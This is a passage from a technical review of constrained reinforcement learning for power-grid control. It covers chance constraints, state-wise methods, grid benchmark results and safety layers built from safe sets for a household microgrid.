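Each chance constraint must also be stricter when there are more limits. If a grid has 100 lines, each with its own chance constraint, keeping the yearly chance of any violation to 1% requires a chance of about one in a billion per line at each step.

Violations on a real grid are not independent, because a heatwave or a failed line can keep flows high for hours. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of violating steps, but it does change how they are distributed. If violations come in runs of 50 steps that start independently of each other, a controller with a violation probability of 0.0001 per step averages 0.21 runs a year and has about a 19% chance of at least one. Each run, however, lasts more than four hours. A per-step probability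 of about one in 200,000 is then low enough to keep the yearly chance of a violation at 1%.

In the extreme case, all the violations have one cause. For example, a controller whose model contains a wrong line rating might exceed the line's true limit at every step of the year. If the chance of such an error is 0.0001, the expected number of violating steps is still 10.5, but the chance of any violation during the year is only 0.0001.

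The yearly chance of a violation is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, however the steps are correlated. One in ten million per step is therefore always strict enough for a 1% yearly limit, and independence is close to the worst case. If a designer knows only that the chance is 0.0001 per step, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 1.

### Limiting the worst step

Some methods constrain single steps instead of the total. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCPO, which limits the expected value of the highest step cost in an episode. The state includes the highest step cost so far, and the algorithm counts only the amount by which each new step cost exceeds it. If a line's overloads over five steps are 0%, 3%, 1%, 8% and 2%, the amounts counted are 0, 3, 0, 5 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 8. Because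 the maximum is now a sum, an algorithm similar to CPO can constrain it.

SCPO's guarantee depends on how the cost is defined. If a step has a cost of 1 when it violates a limit and 0 otherwise, the highest cost in an episode is 1 whenever the episode contains a violation. The expected highest cost is then the probability of a violation during the episode, so SCPO enforces a joint chance constraint. If the cost is instead the size of the overload, an average maximum of 1% would allow an overload of 43%, as in the Czech incident, on one day in 43 if the other days had none.

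Unlike CPO, SCPO adds the worst-case error to the constraint, so the policy stays within the limit after each update if the algorithm solves the update exactly. That error term grows in proportion to episode length, so for the same size of policy change and the same largest advantage, a month-long episode needs a margin 30 times as large as a day-long one.

In practice, SCPO relies on the same sampling and linear approximations as CPO. In one test with a simulated robot, the true value ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 and the bound was about 0.001 above it, except early in training, when the two overlapped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in expectation and that violations can still occur in use.

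In tests on simulated robots with the cost limit set to zero, SCPO came close to the limit in most tests, while CPO and Lagrangian methods did not. On a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took longer routes around hazards and so had more steps per episode in which it could incur a cost.

A successor called ASCPO also takes account of how much the highest cost varies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, write $X$ for the highest step cost in an episode and require

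$$\mathbb{E}[X] + k\,\mathrm{Var}(X) \le w$$

They prove that $X$ then stays at or below $w$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(k^2\psi + 1)$, where $\psi$ is the smallest value the variance can take. The proof does not require a model of the system, but it requires $\psi$ to be above zero. If $\psi$ is 0.01, 99% confidence requires a $k$ of about 100.

This assumption fits badly with the method's aim, because a policy that never breaks a limit can have a highest cost of 0 in every episode, and so a variance of zero. If $\psi$ is zero, the formula gives a confidence of zero for any $k$, even though the policy is safe. A margin of $k$ standard deviations would avoid the problem, because Cantelli's inequality then gives a confidence of $1 - 1/(k^2+1)$ whatever the variance is. With that margin, $k = 10$ is enough for 99%.

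The guarantee also covers only one episode. If an episode is a day and days are independent, a 1% chance of exceeding the limit each day means a 97% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. As with SCPO, the algorithm has to estimate the mean and variance from samples.

### Training on the probability itself

Chen and colleagues apply a Lagrangian method directly to the joint chance constraint. Each update depends on how a small change in the policy would affect the probability of completing an episode without a violation. They derive a formula for this effect and test two ways of estimating it.

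In the simpler version, an episode contributes to the safety part of the update only if every step was within limits. This wastes a lot of data when episodes are long. If a half-trained policy has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, only about one month-long episode in 5,700 contributes anything. The other version also learns to estimate the chance of staying within limits from the current step to the end of the episode. This lets steps before a violation contribute, which makes the update less noisy.

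In one test, the target was for a simulated spacecraft to stay within a speed limit throughout the descent in 95% of its landings. The shares below are averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Landings within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Constraint on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, simpler estimate | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, estimate with learned probabilities | 95.3% |

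Only the version with learned probabilities reached the target. It also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy. However, a grid would need a target far stricter than 95%, and stricter targets make violations rarer and therefore harder to learn from.

The theorem behind this method, like many for Lagrangian methods, guarantees the 95% only as an average over all the policies produced during training. It also assumes that the algorithm nearly solves the RL problem between changes to the weight, but in the experiments the algorithm made only one policy update between changes. Paternain and colleagues make a similar assumption for their budget version and also need a policy network rich enough to approximate any policy. Their convergence theorem shows that training approaches the best achievable return, but it does not bound the final policy's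 chance of a violation.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues aim to keep the total cost within budget with probability one. They add the remaining budget $z$ to the state and update it at every step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Once the remaining budget $z$ is below zero, every step has an infinite penalty. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so the best policy never exceeds it if that can be avoided. Without discounting, a budget of three overloaded steps a day would allow at most three on any day. With a budget of zero, the constraint must hold at every step with probability one.

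The policy also takes the remaining budget as an input, so it can choose safer actions as the budget runs out. An ordinary CMDP policy depends only on the state of the grid, so it acts the same way whether or not it has already overloaded a line that day.

Discounting also undermines this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 1, a controller that has no violations in the first 459 steps, or about 38 hours, can break a limit at every later step and still stay within the budget.

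An algorithm cannot train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace them with a large finite number. They prove that the value of the best policy approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as this number grows. The proof assumes bounded costs and a closed and bounded range of actions. It also assumes that small changes in state or action have small effects on what happens next, which may not hold when a circuit breaker trips.

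With a finite penalty, the best policy may still exceed the budget occasionally. If overspending carries a penalty equivalent to €1 million, a dispatch plan that saves €1,000 a day is still the better choice as long as it overspends less than once in 1,000 days. In the original problem, if some rare fault would exhaust the budget whatever the controller did, every policy would have an infinite expected cost, so there would be no basis for choosing between them.

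The method in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* also tracks past costs, and it caps the penalty for each further violation. With this cap, the bound on total violation during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 times as many steps, the bound on the total is about ten times as large, and the bound on the average per step is about a tenth as large. The result applies to systems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires a policy that meets the constraint by a known margin. Steps with costs below the limit can offset violations at other steps, so the guarantee limits the average but does not prevent violations at particular steps.

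### Starting states and every-step guarantees

The term "state-wise" can also refer to the state in which an episode starts. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), by Ma, Guan and colleagues, requires the expected discounted cost to be within budget from each starting state, not just on average across them. Suppose one day in ten starts in a heatwave. An ordinary budget of 0.5 overloaded steps a day allows five on each of those days if the other days have none. The state-wise requirement rules this out, but it still averages over everything that happens after the start, so it isn't an every-step constraint.

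From some starting states, no policy can satisfy an every-step constraint. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car braking in an emergency. If it can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it will inevitably hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Their method, like some others, gives each state its own penalty weight, which in theory grows without limit where no safe policy exists. In practice, they treat a weight above a chosen threshold as a sign that no policy can keep the system safe from that state. A controller under an every-step constraint has to avoid entering such states.

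*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that aim to keep the cost of every step within a limit, either throughout training or only once it has finished. The survey lists no theoretical guarantee for the Lagrangian approach. The methods it lists as having a guarantee during training typically assume a known model of the system, a simulator that the controller can query before acting, or a limit on how sharply the system can respond to a change in action. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues call it impossible to guarantee every-step safety during training without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. A learner without that knowledge may have to try an action to find out whether it breaks a limit.

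## How often do constrained controllers break limits in tests?

Constrained controllers still break limits in grid simulations, though how often varies widely between tests. In one scheduling test, a Lagrangian method cut the share of time with an overloaded line from 36% to 6% but more than doubled the operating cost. In tests of voltage control and line switching, Lagrangian controllers often broke limits more than controllers with no cost budget, and some could not keep the grid running for a day.

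### What gets counted

A test can count the time steps with a violation or the episodes that contain one, or it can measure how large each violation is or how long it lasts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report enough of these measures in *PowerZooJax* to show how much the choice matters. PowerZooJax is a set of five simulated grid tasks, each written as a CMDP with costs separate from the reward. In its transmission task, a controller trained with ordinary PPO overloaded at least one line in 35.5% of half-hour steps, about six times as often as one trained with PPO-Lagrangian (5.9%).

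The violation score in this task is the number of megawatts by which flows exceed line capacity, added up over all lines and steps. It averaged 248 a day for PPO, about 140 times the 1.76 for PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained controller. In steps with an overload, the excess averaged about 15 MW for PPO and 0.6 MW for PPO-Lagrangian. Both controllers still failed the pass mark that Pan and colleagues set for this task, which is no violation at any step.

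None of these figures shows how many days had an overload. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 2.8 overloaded half-hours a day, which could mean a few every day or overloads all day on 6% of days.

The simulator calculates flows once every half hour, so it can't distinguish a five-minute overload from one that lasts 30 minutes. The difference can matter on a real line, because some emergency ratings apply for only 15 minutes.

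Tests of line switching usually report survival, the share of an episode during which the grid keeps running. Survival affects how to interpret every other count, because lines cannot overload after the grid collapses. A controller that blacks out the grid on the first day may have fewer overloads per episode than one that keeps it running for a month.

### Scheduling generators on a 118-bus grid

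PowerZooJax's transmission task is unit commitment, which means deciding which generators should run at each time. It uses a standard test grid with 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 54 generators. Every half-hour for a day, the controller chooses which generators to run and a preferred output for each. An optimiser inside the simulator then sets the actual outputs based on those preferences, ramp limits and line capacities.

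The reward is the negative of the operating cost. Two safety costs cover line overloads and spare capacity falling below 5% of demand. PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of zero on each safety cost. Pan and colleagues trained the controllers on British demand, wind and solar data from April to December 2025 and tested them on data from January to March 2026.

The tests compared the two learned controllers with two simple rules. The merit-order rule switches on generators from the cheapest upwards until their capacity covers demand plus 5%, and it ignores line limits. The other rule keeps every generator on. The tests also ran all four under two harder conditions, without retraining the learned controllers. One condition cut every line's rating to 85% of normal, and the other raised demand by 15%.

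| Controller | Cost per day | Steps with reserve shortfall | Steps with overload | With lower line ratings | With higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58M | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89M | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | £4.34M | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The first three columns of figures cover ordinary conditions. The paper's main text describes the percentages as shares of "all evaluations", but its appendix defines them as shares of half-hour steps. The percentages are averages over five training runs with 50 simulated days each, or 12,000 steps per controller. PPO therefore had an overloaded line for about eight and a half hours a day, and PPO-Lagrangian for about 85 minutes.

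PPO kept its operating cost low partly by breaking limits. As training went on, its cost fell while overloads and reserve shortfalls became more common. PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls in training or in any of the three test conditions. The reserve limit is probably easier to learn than the overload limit because reserve depends only on the total capacity switched on, so running more generators always helps. Overloads also depend on where the power enters the grid.

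One simple rule, keeping every generator on, led to fewer overloads than PPO-Lagrangian in all three conditions, and to less than a third as many when line ratings were lower. Compared with this rule, PPO-Lagrangian saved £840,000 a day, or 19%. An operator who treats line limits as strict would not accept more overloads for that saving, but one who tolerates small, brief overloads might.

Pan and colleagues do not test a unit commitment optimiser, which operators normally use, so their results don't show whether any schedule would have avoided all overloads or what it would have cost. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's small remaining overloads may come from the simulator, whose optimiser stops after 200 iterations and may leave flows slightly above capacity.

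PPO-Lagrangian also trained with a learning rate one-sixth as large as PPO's, so its policy changed more slowly. The lower rate is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in overloads, but it means the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

### Voltage control on two feeders

The first of PowerZooJax's two distribution tasks uses a feeder with 33 buses. The controller manages six flexible loads, which it can cut or postpone by up to two hours. Its reward is higher when the wires lose less energy, and the cost is the number of buses with a voltage more than 6% above or below nominal. The table below gives results in ordinary conditions. The last column adds up the number of buses outside this voltage range at each of the 12,000 steps.

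| Controller | Energy lost per day | Bus violations in 250 simulated days |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 2,480 |
| Local voltage rule | 2.86 MWh | 845 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2.32 MWh | 657 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 MWh | 208 |
| PPO with a remaining budget | 1.94 MWh | 35 |
| PPO | 1.94 MWh | 4 |

Soft actor-critic is another common RL algorithm, used here without a constraint. Under the local voltage rule, each flexible load responds only to the voltage at its own bus.

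PPO-Lagrangian had 92% fewer violations than no control and 75% fewer than the local rule, but ordinary PPO, which had no penalty for voltage violations, had only four in 250 days. Pan and colleagues describe low losses and safe voltages as conflicting aims on this feeder, yet the controller with the lowest losses also had the fewest violations. The feeder has no local generation in this task, so its voltage problems are almost certainly low voltages. Cutting demand raises low voltages and reduces losses, so PPO could learn to stay within limits without a constraint.

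PPO achieved this by cutting roughly 17 MWh of customers' demand a day and postponing another 11 MWh. The reward doesn't penalize either, though a real operator would normally have to compensate those customers. PPO-Lagrangian cut and postponed much less. Pan and colleagues suggest that once violations became rare, the algorithm had too few to learn from and settled on a cautious policy. That caution probably made voltages worse, because using the flexible loads more would have raised voltages.

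The PPO variant with a remaining budget uses the method of Sootla and colleagues, which gives the policy its remaining violation budget as an input. It did almost as well as PPO, but its budget was 192 violations a day. The feeder has only about ten a day without any control, so the budget can hardly have affected what the controller learned, and the result is weak evidence for the method.

The second distribution task has a feeder with 141 buses and 12 devices: four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. A separate agent controls each device and observes only that device, the voltages nearby and a short summary of the whole feeder. The agents share a reward for reducing losses. The next table shows how many half-hour steps per day had any voltage violation, averaged over five training runs with 30 test days each.

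| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Higher demand | Limits narrowed from ±6% to ±4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0.93 | 8.73 |
| Local voltage rule | 0 | 0.33 | 5.97 |
| PPO with a fixed voltage penalty | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.007 | 0.83 | 7.94 |

In ordinary conditions, PPO-Lagrangian broke limits in one step in 150 days, and no other controller broke any. With higher demand, PPO-Lagrangian broke limits in 0.83 steps a day, more than three times as often as PPO with a fixed penalty and only slightly less often than with no control. The local voltage rule, which involves no learning, also broke limits less often than PPO-Lagrangian.

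Pan and colleagues use as their reference the version whose reward includes a fixed penalty for voltage violations, so it isn't unconstrained in the usual sense. The test therefore compares a fixed penalty with an adjustable one. Doubling the fixed penalty left the number of violations almost unchanged. If the training days had as few violations as the ordinary test days, neither kind of penalty would have had much effect.

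A more likely explanation is that the fixed-penalty agents reduced losses by coordinating reactive power, which also supported the voltage. The Lagrangian agents used their devices less and hardly reduced losses. They had a single weight for three costs, one of which rises when a solar inverter curtails its output or a battery runs into its charge limits. That weight may have discouraged the agents from using their devices, even when doing so would have helped keep voltages within limits.

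A test in which no controller breaks a limit can't show which one is safer. PowerZooJax's fifth task, a microgrid that supplies a data centre, has this problem. Two learned controllers with fixed penalties ran it for 50 simulated days in ordinary conditions without a power shortfall or overheating, but so did three simple rules, including one that does no scheduling.

### Switching lines on a 14-bus grid

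RL2Grid is a harder test because its controllers change the grid's layout and can break it apart. Marchesini and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on the smallest of its grids, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. They selected the 50 switching actions, out of more than 200, that had kept the grid running longest in trial simulations.

The researchers trained separate controllers for two constraints. The first counts steps at which supply falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes an island, and its threshold is zero. The second counts the lines at each step that are overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload. Its threshold appears to be 50 for the whole month, although one caption in the paper swaps the two thresholds. A single line that stays overloaded or disconnected for a little over four hours would reach 50.

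PPO without constraints kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. The PPO-Lagrangian controllers failed to control the grid effectively and still often exceeded their thresholds. They also had more severe overloads than the unconstrained controllers, although one of their two constraints was meant to limit overloads.

Marchesini and colleagues hypothesize that the constraints made it too hard for the controller to learn to run the grid at all. Avoiding overloads on this grid takes skill, and the successful controllers actively rearranged connections and kept spare capacity on the lines. A controller early in training does not yet know which switching action relieves an overloaded line, so nearly everything it tries leads to a penalty. If the penalty weight rises before the controller has found actions that work, the penalties can outweigh the reward that would have guided it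 towards them, and it keeps overloading lines.

The explanation is plausible, but Marchesini and colleagues do not test it. They could have done so by starting from a trained PPO policy and then adding the constraint, or by tightening the threshold gradually. The rewards also differ, because the unconstrained task includes a fixed penalty for each disconnected line. The constrained tasks appear to leave this penalty out, and only the overload constraint counts such lines as a cost.

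Having the controller act only when a line exceeded 95% of its capacity helped far more than the constraints did. With this rule, PPO's average survival rose from 74% to 99% of the month, and that of another algorithm, DQN, rose from 7% to 86%. Human operators also prefer to leave the layout alone in normal conditions.

Marchesini and colleagues did not test constrained controllers on their larger grids. Even unconstrained PPO with switching actions kept those grids running for only 4% to 7% of the month, and for at most 29% when helped by rules like the one above.

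### Several agents on the same grid

In a follow-up, *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided control of the 14-substation grid among three agents, each responsible for one area. They trained the agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and with a Lagrangian version of MAPPO. They also trained single controllers that could see the whole grid. The two constraints were nearly the same as in RL2Grid, with thresholds of zero and 50. The table gives average survival in 28-day episodes on two years of test data.

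| Controller | No constraint | Limit on unmet demand and islands | Limit on overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 79% | 19% | 4% |
| Single controller | 38% | 4% | 1% |

A controller that took no action kept the grid running for 18% of an episode. Only one of the four constrained controllers did better, at 19%. Its agents tended to settle on a single switching change that gave the lines more spare capacity, and then took no further action.

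The constrained controllers' survival figures cast doubt on Marchesini and colleagues' view that the results on constraint satisfaction are promising. By their definitions, an episode ends early when an island forms or demand goes unmet, and the first constraint counts both as violations. With an average survival of 19%, no more than 19% of episodes can have run to the end, so at least 81% must have contained a violation, although the threshold was zero. A collapse adds only one or two to an episode's total cost, so the average cost can look close to zero even when almost every episode ends in a blackout.

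The overload constraint has the opposite problem, because a collapse makes it easier to satisfy. An agent that survives 1% of an episode on average has about 80 steps, or less than seven hours, in which to overload a line, compared with 8,064 steps in a full episode. The three agents with this constraint lasted about 27 hours on average. Dividing overloads by the hours that the grid stayed up would remove the advantage of collapsing early.

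Results on this grid also depend heavily on the set-up. A single PPO controller without constraints survived for 74% of the month in RL2Grid but only 38% in the newer benchmark. The benchmarks differ in their reward weights, their discounting of future rewards and probably the available actions. The rule of doing nothing while lines have spare capacity raised survival to 99% in RL2Grid, but controllers with a similar rule reached only about 20% in the newer benchmark. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule gave the three agents too few chances to practise coordinated switching. Since the same algorithm's results can vary this much for reasons unrelated to safety, one poor result for a Lagrangian method is not strong evidence against constrained RL in general.

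Adjusting generators and batteries was easier than switching. On a grid with 118 substations, a single PPO controller without constraints survived for 67% of an episode and a team of agents for 58%, compared with 29% for doing nothing. Marchesini and colleagues did not test constrained controllers on this task. The task might be a fairer test of the Lagrangian method, because the controllers already run the grid reasonably well and a constraint would have something to improve.

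### What five training runs can show

The neural network starts training with random weights, and the algorithm tries random actions, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several seeds, numbers that determine the random choices, and all three benchmarks use five.

Five runs are enough to reveal a large difference between methods, but not to establish a failure rate. In unit commitment, the gap between PPO and PPO-Lagrangian is wide and has the same direction in every test condition. PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls in its five runs, but if 45% of all training runs produced a policy with shortfalls, five runs in a row without shortfalls would still happen 5% of the time.

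An average over runs can also hide a bad policy. An average overload rate of 6% could mean that all five policies overload a line at about 6% of steps, or that four never do and the fifth does at 30% of steps. Pan and colleagues plot the uncertainty across runs but do not list the rate for each one. An operator would install a single policy and would need to know the rate for that policy.

Their significance tests cover measures such as operating cost and energy losses, not violation rates. The tests also treat each simulated day as separate evidence. In unit commitment, they compare 250 pairs of days, and the reported p-value for a cost difference is below 0.0001. But those days come from only five trained policies per method. If the same kind of test used one average per policy, it would have five pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

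The 250 test days of unit commitment overlap because they come from a 90-day period in one winter. Even 250 independent days without a reserve shortfall would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with shortfalls on 1.2% of days, or about four days a year.

The constrained controllers in these benchmarks also faced few of the events that most worry operators. The 14-substation grid has planned maintenance, but only the larger grids have unexpected line failures. PowerZooJax's unit commitment task lowers line ratings and raises demand but does not remove a line. None of the three benchmarks checks the N-1 criterion. Marchesini and colleagues say future versions need this check, and they also want larger grids and real data. For all these reasons, the violation rates could be much higher on a real grid.

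The benchmarks may underestimate what constrained RL can do. With one exception, their constrained controllers use a basic Lagrangian method, which became a standard baseline after OpenAI included it in Safety Gym, a 2019 set of simulated robot tasks. The exception is the remaining-budget method, whose budget was too loose to matter. The benchmarks do not test CPO or the newer methods that limit the worst step. Marchesini and colleagues also limited computing time, stopping every RL2Grid run after 48 hours, and expected to find better settings later.

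### From simulation to the control room

Pan and colleagues warn that a good score on PowerZooJax does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid. For MARL2Grid-TR, Marchesini and colleagues suggest moving towards real use in stages, starting with offline simulation and then shadow mode, in which a controller receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. They also propose safety filters that check actions before they reach the grid.

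In 2019–20, the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China ran a prototype RL program on live data. Every five minutes, the program received a snapshot of the grid and proposed settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. Its developers used soft actor-critic with penalties in the reward, not a CMDP with a cost budget. The trial showed that an RL program can work with a control centre's software and respond in time, but it did not test whether a constrained controller stays within its budget on a real grid.

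## How can a controller be kept within limits at every step?

A safety layer can keep a controller within limits at every step if the layer's model of the grid is right and a safe action exists. The layer is a program between the controller and the grid that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, usually the nearest. It has to check that each action keeps the next state within limits and leaves a way to stay within them later. Researchers have built such layers for a household microgrid and for small test grids. Formal proofs are harder for larger grids, and one for a 39-bus grid covers only 2.5 seconds of a mild disturbance.

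### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a household battery must never fall below 0.34 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and currently holds 2.40 kWh. The household's net load (demand minus solar output) is 2 kW. The policy's proposed action is to discharge the battery at 3.5 kW and sell the spare 1.5 kW to the main grid. With a discharge efficiency of 98%, the battery would hold 2.34 kWh after one minute, so the action passes a check on the next state.

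After half an hour at the same rate, the battery holds 0.61 kWh and is still within its limit. If the connection to the main grid fails at that moment, the battery can supply the household for only eight minutes, and it is too late to avoid a shortage if the outage lasts longer.

A one-step check can fail in this way whenever an action now reduces the options later. That is true of batteries and of generators with ramp limits. It is much less true of voltage on a distribution feeder, which depends mainly on the power flowing at that moment. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *SAVER*, therefore use a layer that looks no further than the present step. It estimates voltages with a linear formula,

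$$v = v_0 + Rp + Xq$$

where $v_0$ is the voltage at the start of the feeder, $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power at each bus, and $R$ and $X$ describe the lines. The layer then picks the values of $q$ closest to the policy's choice that keep every voltage within 5% of nominal.

On a simulated 13-bus feeder, voltages were outside the limit 0.01% of the time with this layer and 10.82% of the time without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining violations came from errors in the linear formula or from a lack of controllable reactive power. The test covered only about one day, with 14,420 samples at six-second intervals.

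One-step checks have done less well in line switching. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield, a safety layer that blocks unsafe choices from a list of actions. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its rating, it searches a short list of alternatives for the safe action that changes the fewest controls.

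On a 14-bus grid, controllers with the shield lasted an average of 187.6 steps out of a possible 200, compared with 164.3 without it. Malik describes the line limits as hard invariants that hold regardless of the policy's quality. But an average below 200 means some shielded episodes ended early. The paper does not explain these failures. An earlier action, harmless at the time, may have left the grid in a state where nothing on the short list could relieve the next overload.

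### How a safe set solves the problem

A safe set contains the states from which some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system within all limits over the period considered. The layer checks whether the next state is in the safe set, rather than whether it is within limits. In the battery example, 0.61 kWh is within limits but outside the safe set for a one-hour outage.

For a guarantee with no end date, the set $S$ must lie within the limits and have one further property:

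$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an allowed } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $w$ is a disturbance such as a change in demand, and $f$ is the model that gives the next state. $W$ is the set of disturbances the designers chose to cover.

If the grid starts in $S$, the layer can find an action that keeps it in $S$ whichever disturbance in $W$ occurs. The same is true at every later step, so the grid never breaks a limit. The layer still checks only one step ahead, because the calculation of $S$ already accounts for later ones.

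This argument holds for any policy, whether a well-trained neural network or one that outputs random numbers, so the layer can also protect the grid while the policy is learning.

The difficult part is calculating $S$. Testing every combination of battery charges would take too long, because ten batteries with 100 possible levels each have $10^{20}$ combinations. Practical methods instead describe the whole set with a shape that a computer can handle quickly.

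### A microgrid that can survive an hour alone

Eichelbeck and colleagues built a layer of this kind for their 2022 microgrid controller. They tested it on a household with a solar panel, a connection to the main grid and two identical batteries. Each battery can hold between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh and can charge or discharge at up to 3.5 kW. The grid connection can carry up to 5 kW in either direction. The controller, a small neural network trained with PPO, acts once a minute.

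Besides the usual limits, the layer enforces the study's outage requirement, set here at 60 minutes without the main grid. It turns this into a safe set by working backwards from the end of the hour:

1. At the end of the hour, any charge between the minimum and the maximum is acceptable.
2. One minute earlier, a charge is acceptable if some allowed battery output covers the net load for that minute and leads to an acceptable charge at the end.
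3. The calculation discards any charge from step 2 that is outside the battery's own limits.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has gone back 60 minutes.

In symbols, if $S_{60}$ is the set of charges within the battery limits, each earlier set is

$$S_k = \{x \text{ within limits} : Ax + Bu \in S_{k+1} \text{ for some allowed } u\}$$

where $A$ accounts for self-discharge and $B$ for charging and discharging. The safe set is $S_0$.

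With one battery and a constant net load of 2 kW, each minute uses about 0.034 kWh of stored energy. The lowest acceptable charge is therefore 0.34 kWh at the end of the hour, 0.374 kWh one minute earlier, and so on back to the start:

$$0.34 + \frac{2\ \text{kW} \times 1\ \text{h}}{0.98} \approx 2.38\ \text{kWh}$$

The safe set also has an upper limit on battery charge. The model includes no way to switch off the solar panel, so on a sunny day the batteries need room for whatever power the household doesn't use.

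The real calculation uses forecasts that change through the day, so the safe set changes too. Eichelbeck and colleagues assume the least favourable balance of demand and solar output within the forecast's error range. This protects against the batteries running out of charge, but not against overfilling them when there is more sun than expected.

### Constrained zonotopes

The state consists of each battery's charge, so it has one dimension per battery. With two batteries, it is a point on a plane. Each charge must stay between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh, and these limits form a square. For a net load of 2 kW, the two batteries together must hold at least 2.72 kWh, so the safe set is this square with its low-charge corner cut off.

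Eichelbeck and colleagues describe these sets as constrained zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of all the points reachable from a centre by moving along a list of fixed arrows, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. The square has its centre at 3.44 kWh for each battery and two arrows of length 3.10, one for each battery. A zonotope always looks the same after half a turn, so it cannot represent a square with only one corner missing. A constrained zonotope can, because it adds equations that the factors must satisfy:

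$$\{c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,\; F\beta = b\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the columns of $G$ are the arrows, and $\beta$ contains the factors.

The equations can also express power balance. Suppose two batteries must together supply 2 kW during an outage, and each can produce between 0 and 3.5 kW. Their outputs are $1.75 + 1.75\beta_1$ and $1.75 + 1.75\beta_2$ kW, where each $\beta$ is between $-1$ and $1$, so power balance requires $\beta_1 + \beta_2 \approx -0.86$.

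Each backward step stretches a set, adds every point of one set to every point of another, and finds where two sets overlap. The time these operations take grows only polynomially with the number of batteries if the sets are constrained zonotopes. Polytopes in their usual form are also flat-sided shapes, but the time needed to add them grows exponentially.

### Finding the nearest safe action

Once it has the safe set for the next minute, the layer looks for the action $u$ closest to the policy's proposal $a$:

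$$\min_u \|a-u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax+Bu \in S$$

The action must also respect the power limits and keep supply equal to demand. Finding it is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. Batteries lose energy differently when charging and discharging, which would make the constraints nonlinear, so Eichelbeck and colleagues use separate variables for charging and discharging power. The layer took 0.02 seconds on average and 0.23 seconds at most, well within the one-minute step.

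In the one-battery example, the battery holds 2.40 kWh and the policy proposes to discharge it at 3.5 kW. If the forecast net load stays at 2 kW, the battery must still hold 2.38 kWh a minute later. It can therefore give up only about 0.019 kWh, and the highest safe output is

$$(2.400 - 2.381) \times 0.98 \times 60 \approx 1.13\ \text{kW}$$

The layer cuts the discharge to 1.13 kW, so the household buys 0.87 kW instead of selling 1.5 kW. If the battery held 3 kWh, the layer would leave the proposal unchanged.

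The example leaves out self-discharge. The batteries in the study lose 1.2% of their charge an hour. Including this loss would raise the required charge to about 2.40 kWh and cut the safe discharge to about 0.12 kW. Near the edge of the safe set, a small omission from the model can change the action a lot.

The quadratic program also has a solution only if at least one safe action exists. Eichelbeck and colleagues assume that the household's equipment is large enough to meet the one-hour requirement, but they do not prove that a safe action will exist at every step.

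### What the microgrid test found

The test compared three controllers over 50 days simulated from measured demand and solar output. All three had a layer that enforced power balance, power limits and battery limits. They differed only in how they handled the outage requirement. In the table, a shortfall is how far the total charge fell below the minimum in the safe set.

| Controller | Largest shortfall | Average daily cost (penalised agent = 100) |
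|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the full layer | $6.1 \times 10^{-8}$ kWh | 107 |
| Trained with the full layer, run without enforcing the outage requirement | 0.40 kWh | 106 |
| Penalised for breaking the outage requirement | 0.67 kWh | 100 |

With the full layer, the shortfall was tiny, and Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute it to the solver's numerical tolerance. The penalised agent's largest shortfall was enough energy to supply a net load of 2 kW for about 20 minutes, so an outage at the wrong moment could have left the household without power for a third of the hour.

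The full layer raised the daily cost by about 7%. Most of the increase seems to come from what the policy learned, because the policy trained with the full layer still cost 6% more when the layer stopped enforcing the outage requirement. It had probably learned to keep more charge in reserve. Without that enforcement, its largest shortfall was 0.40 kWh, which suggests that training with the layer doesn't make it safe to remove the layer afterwards.

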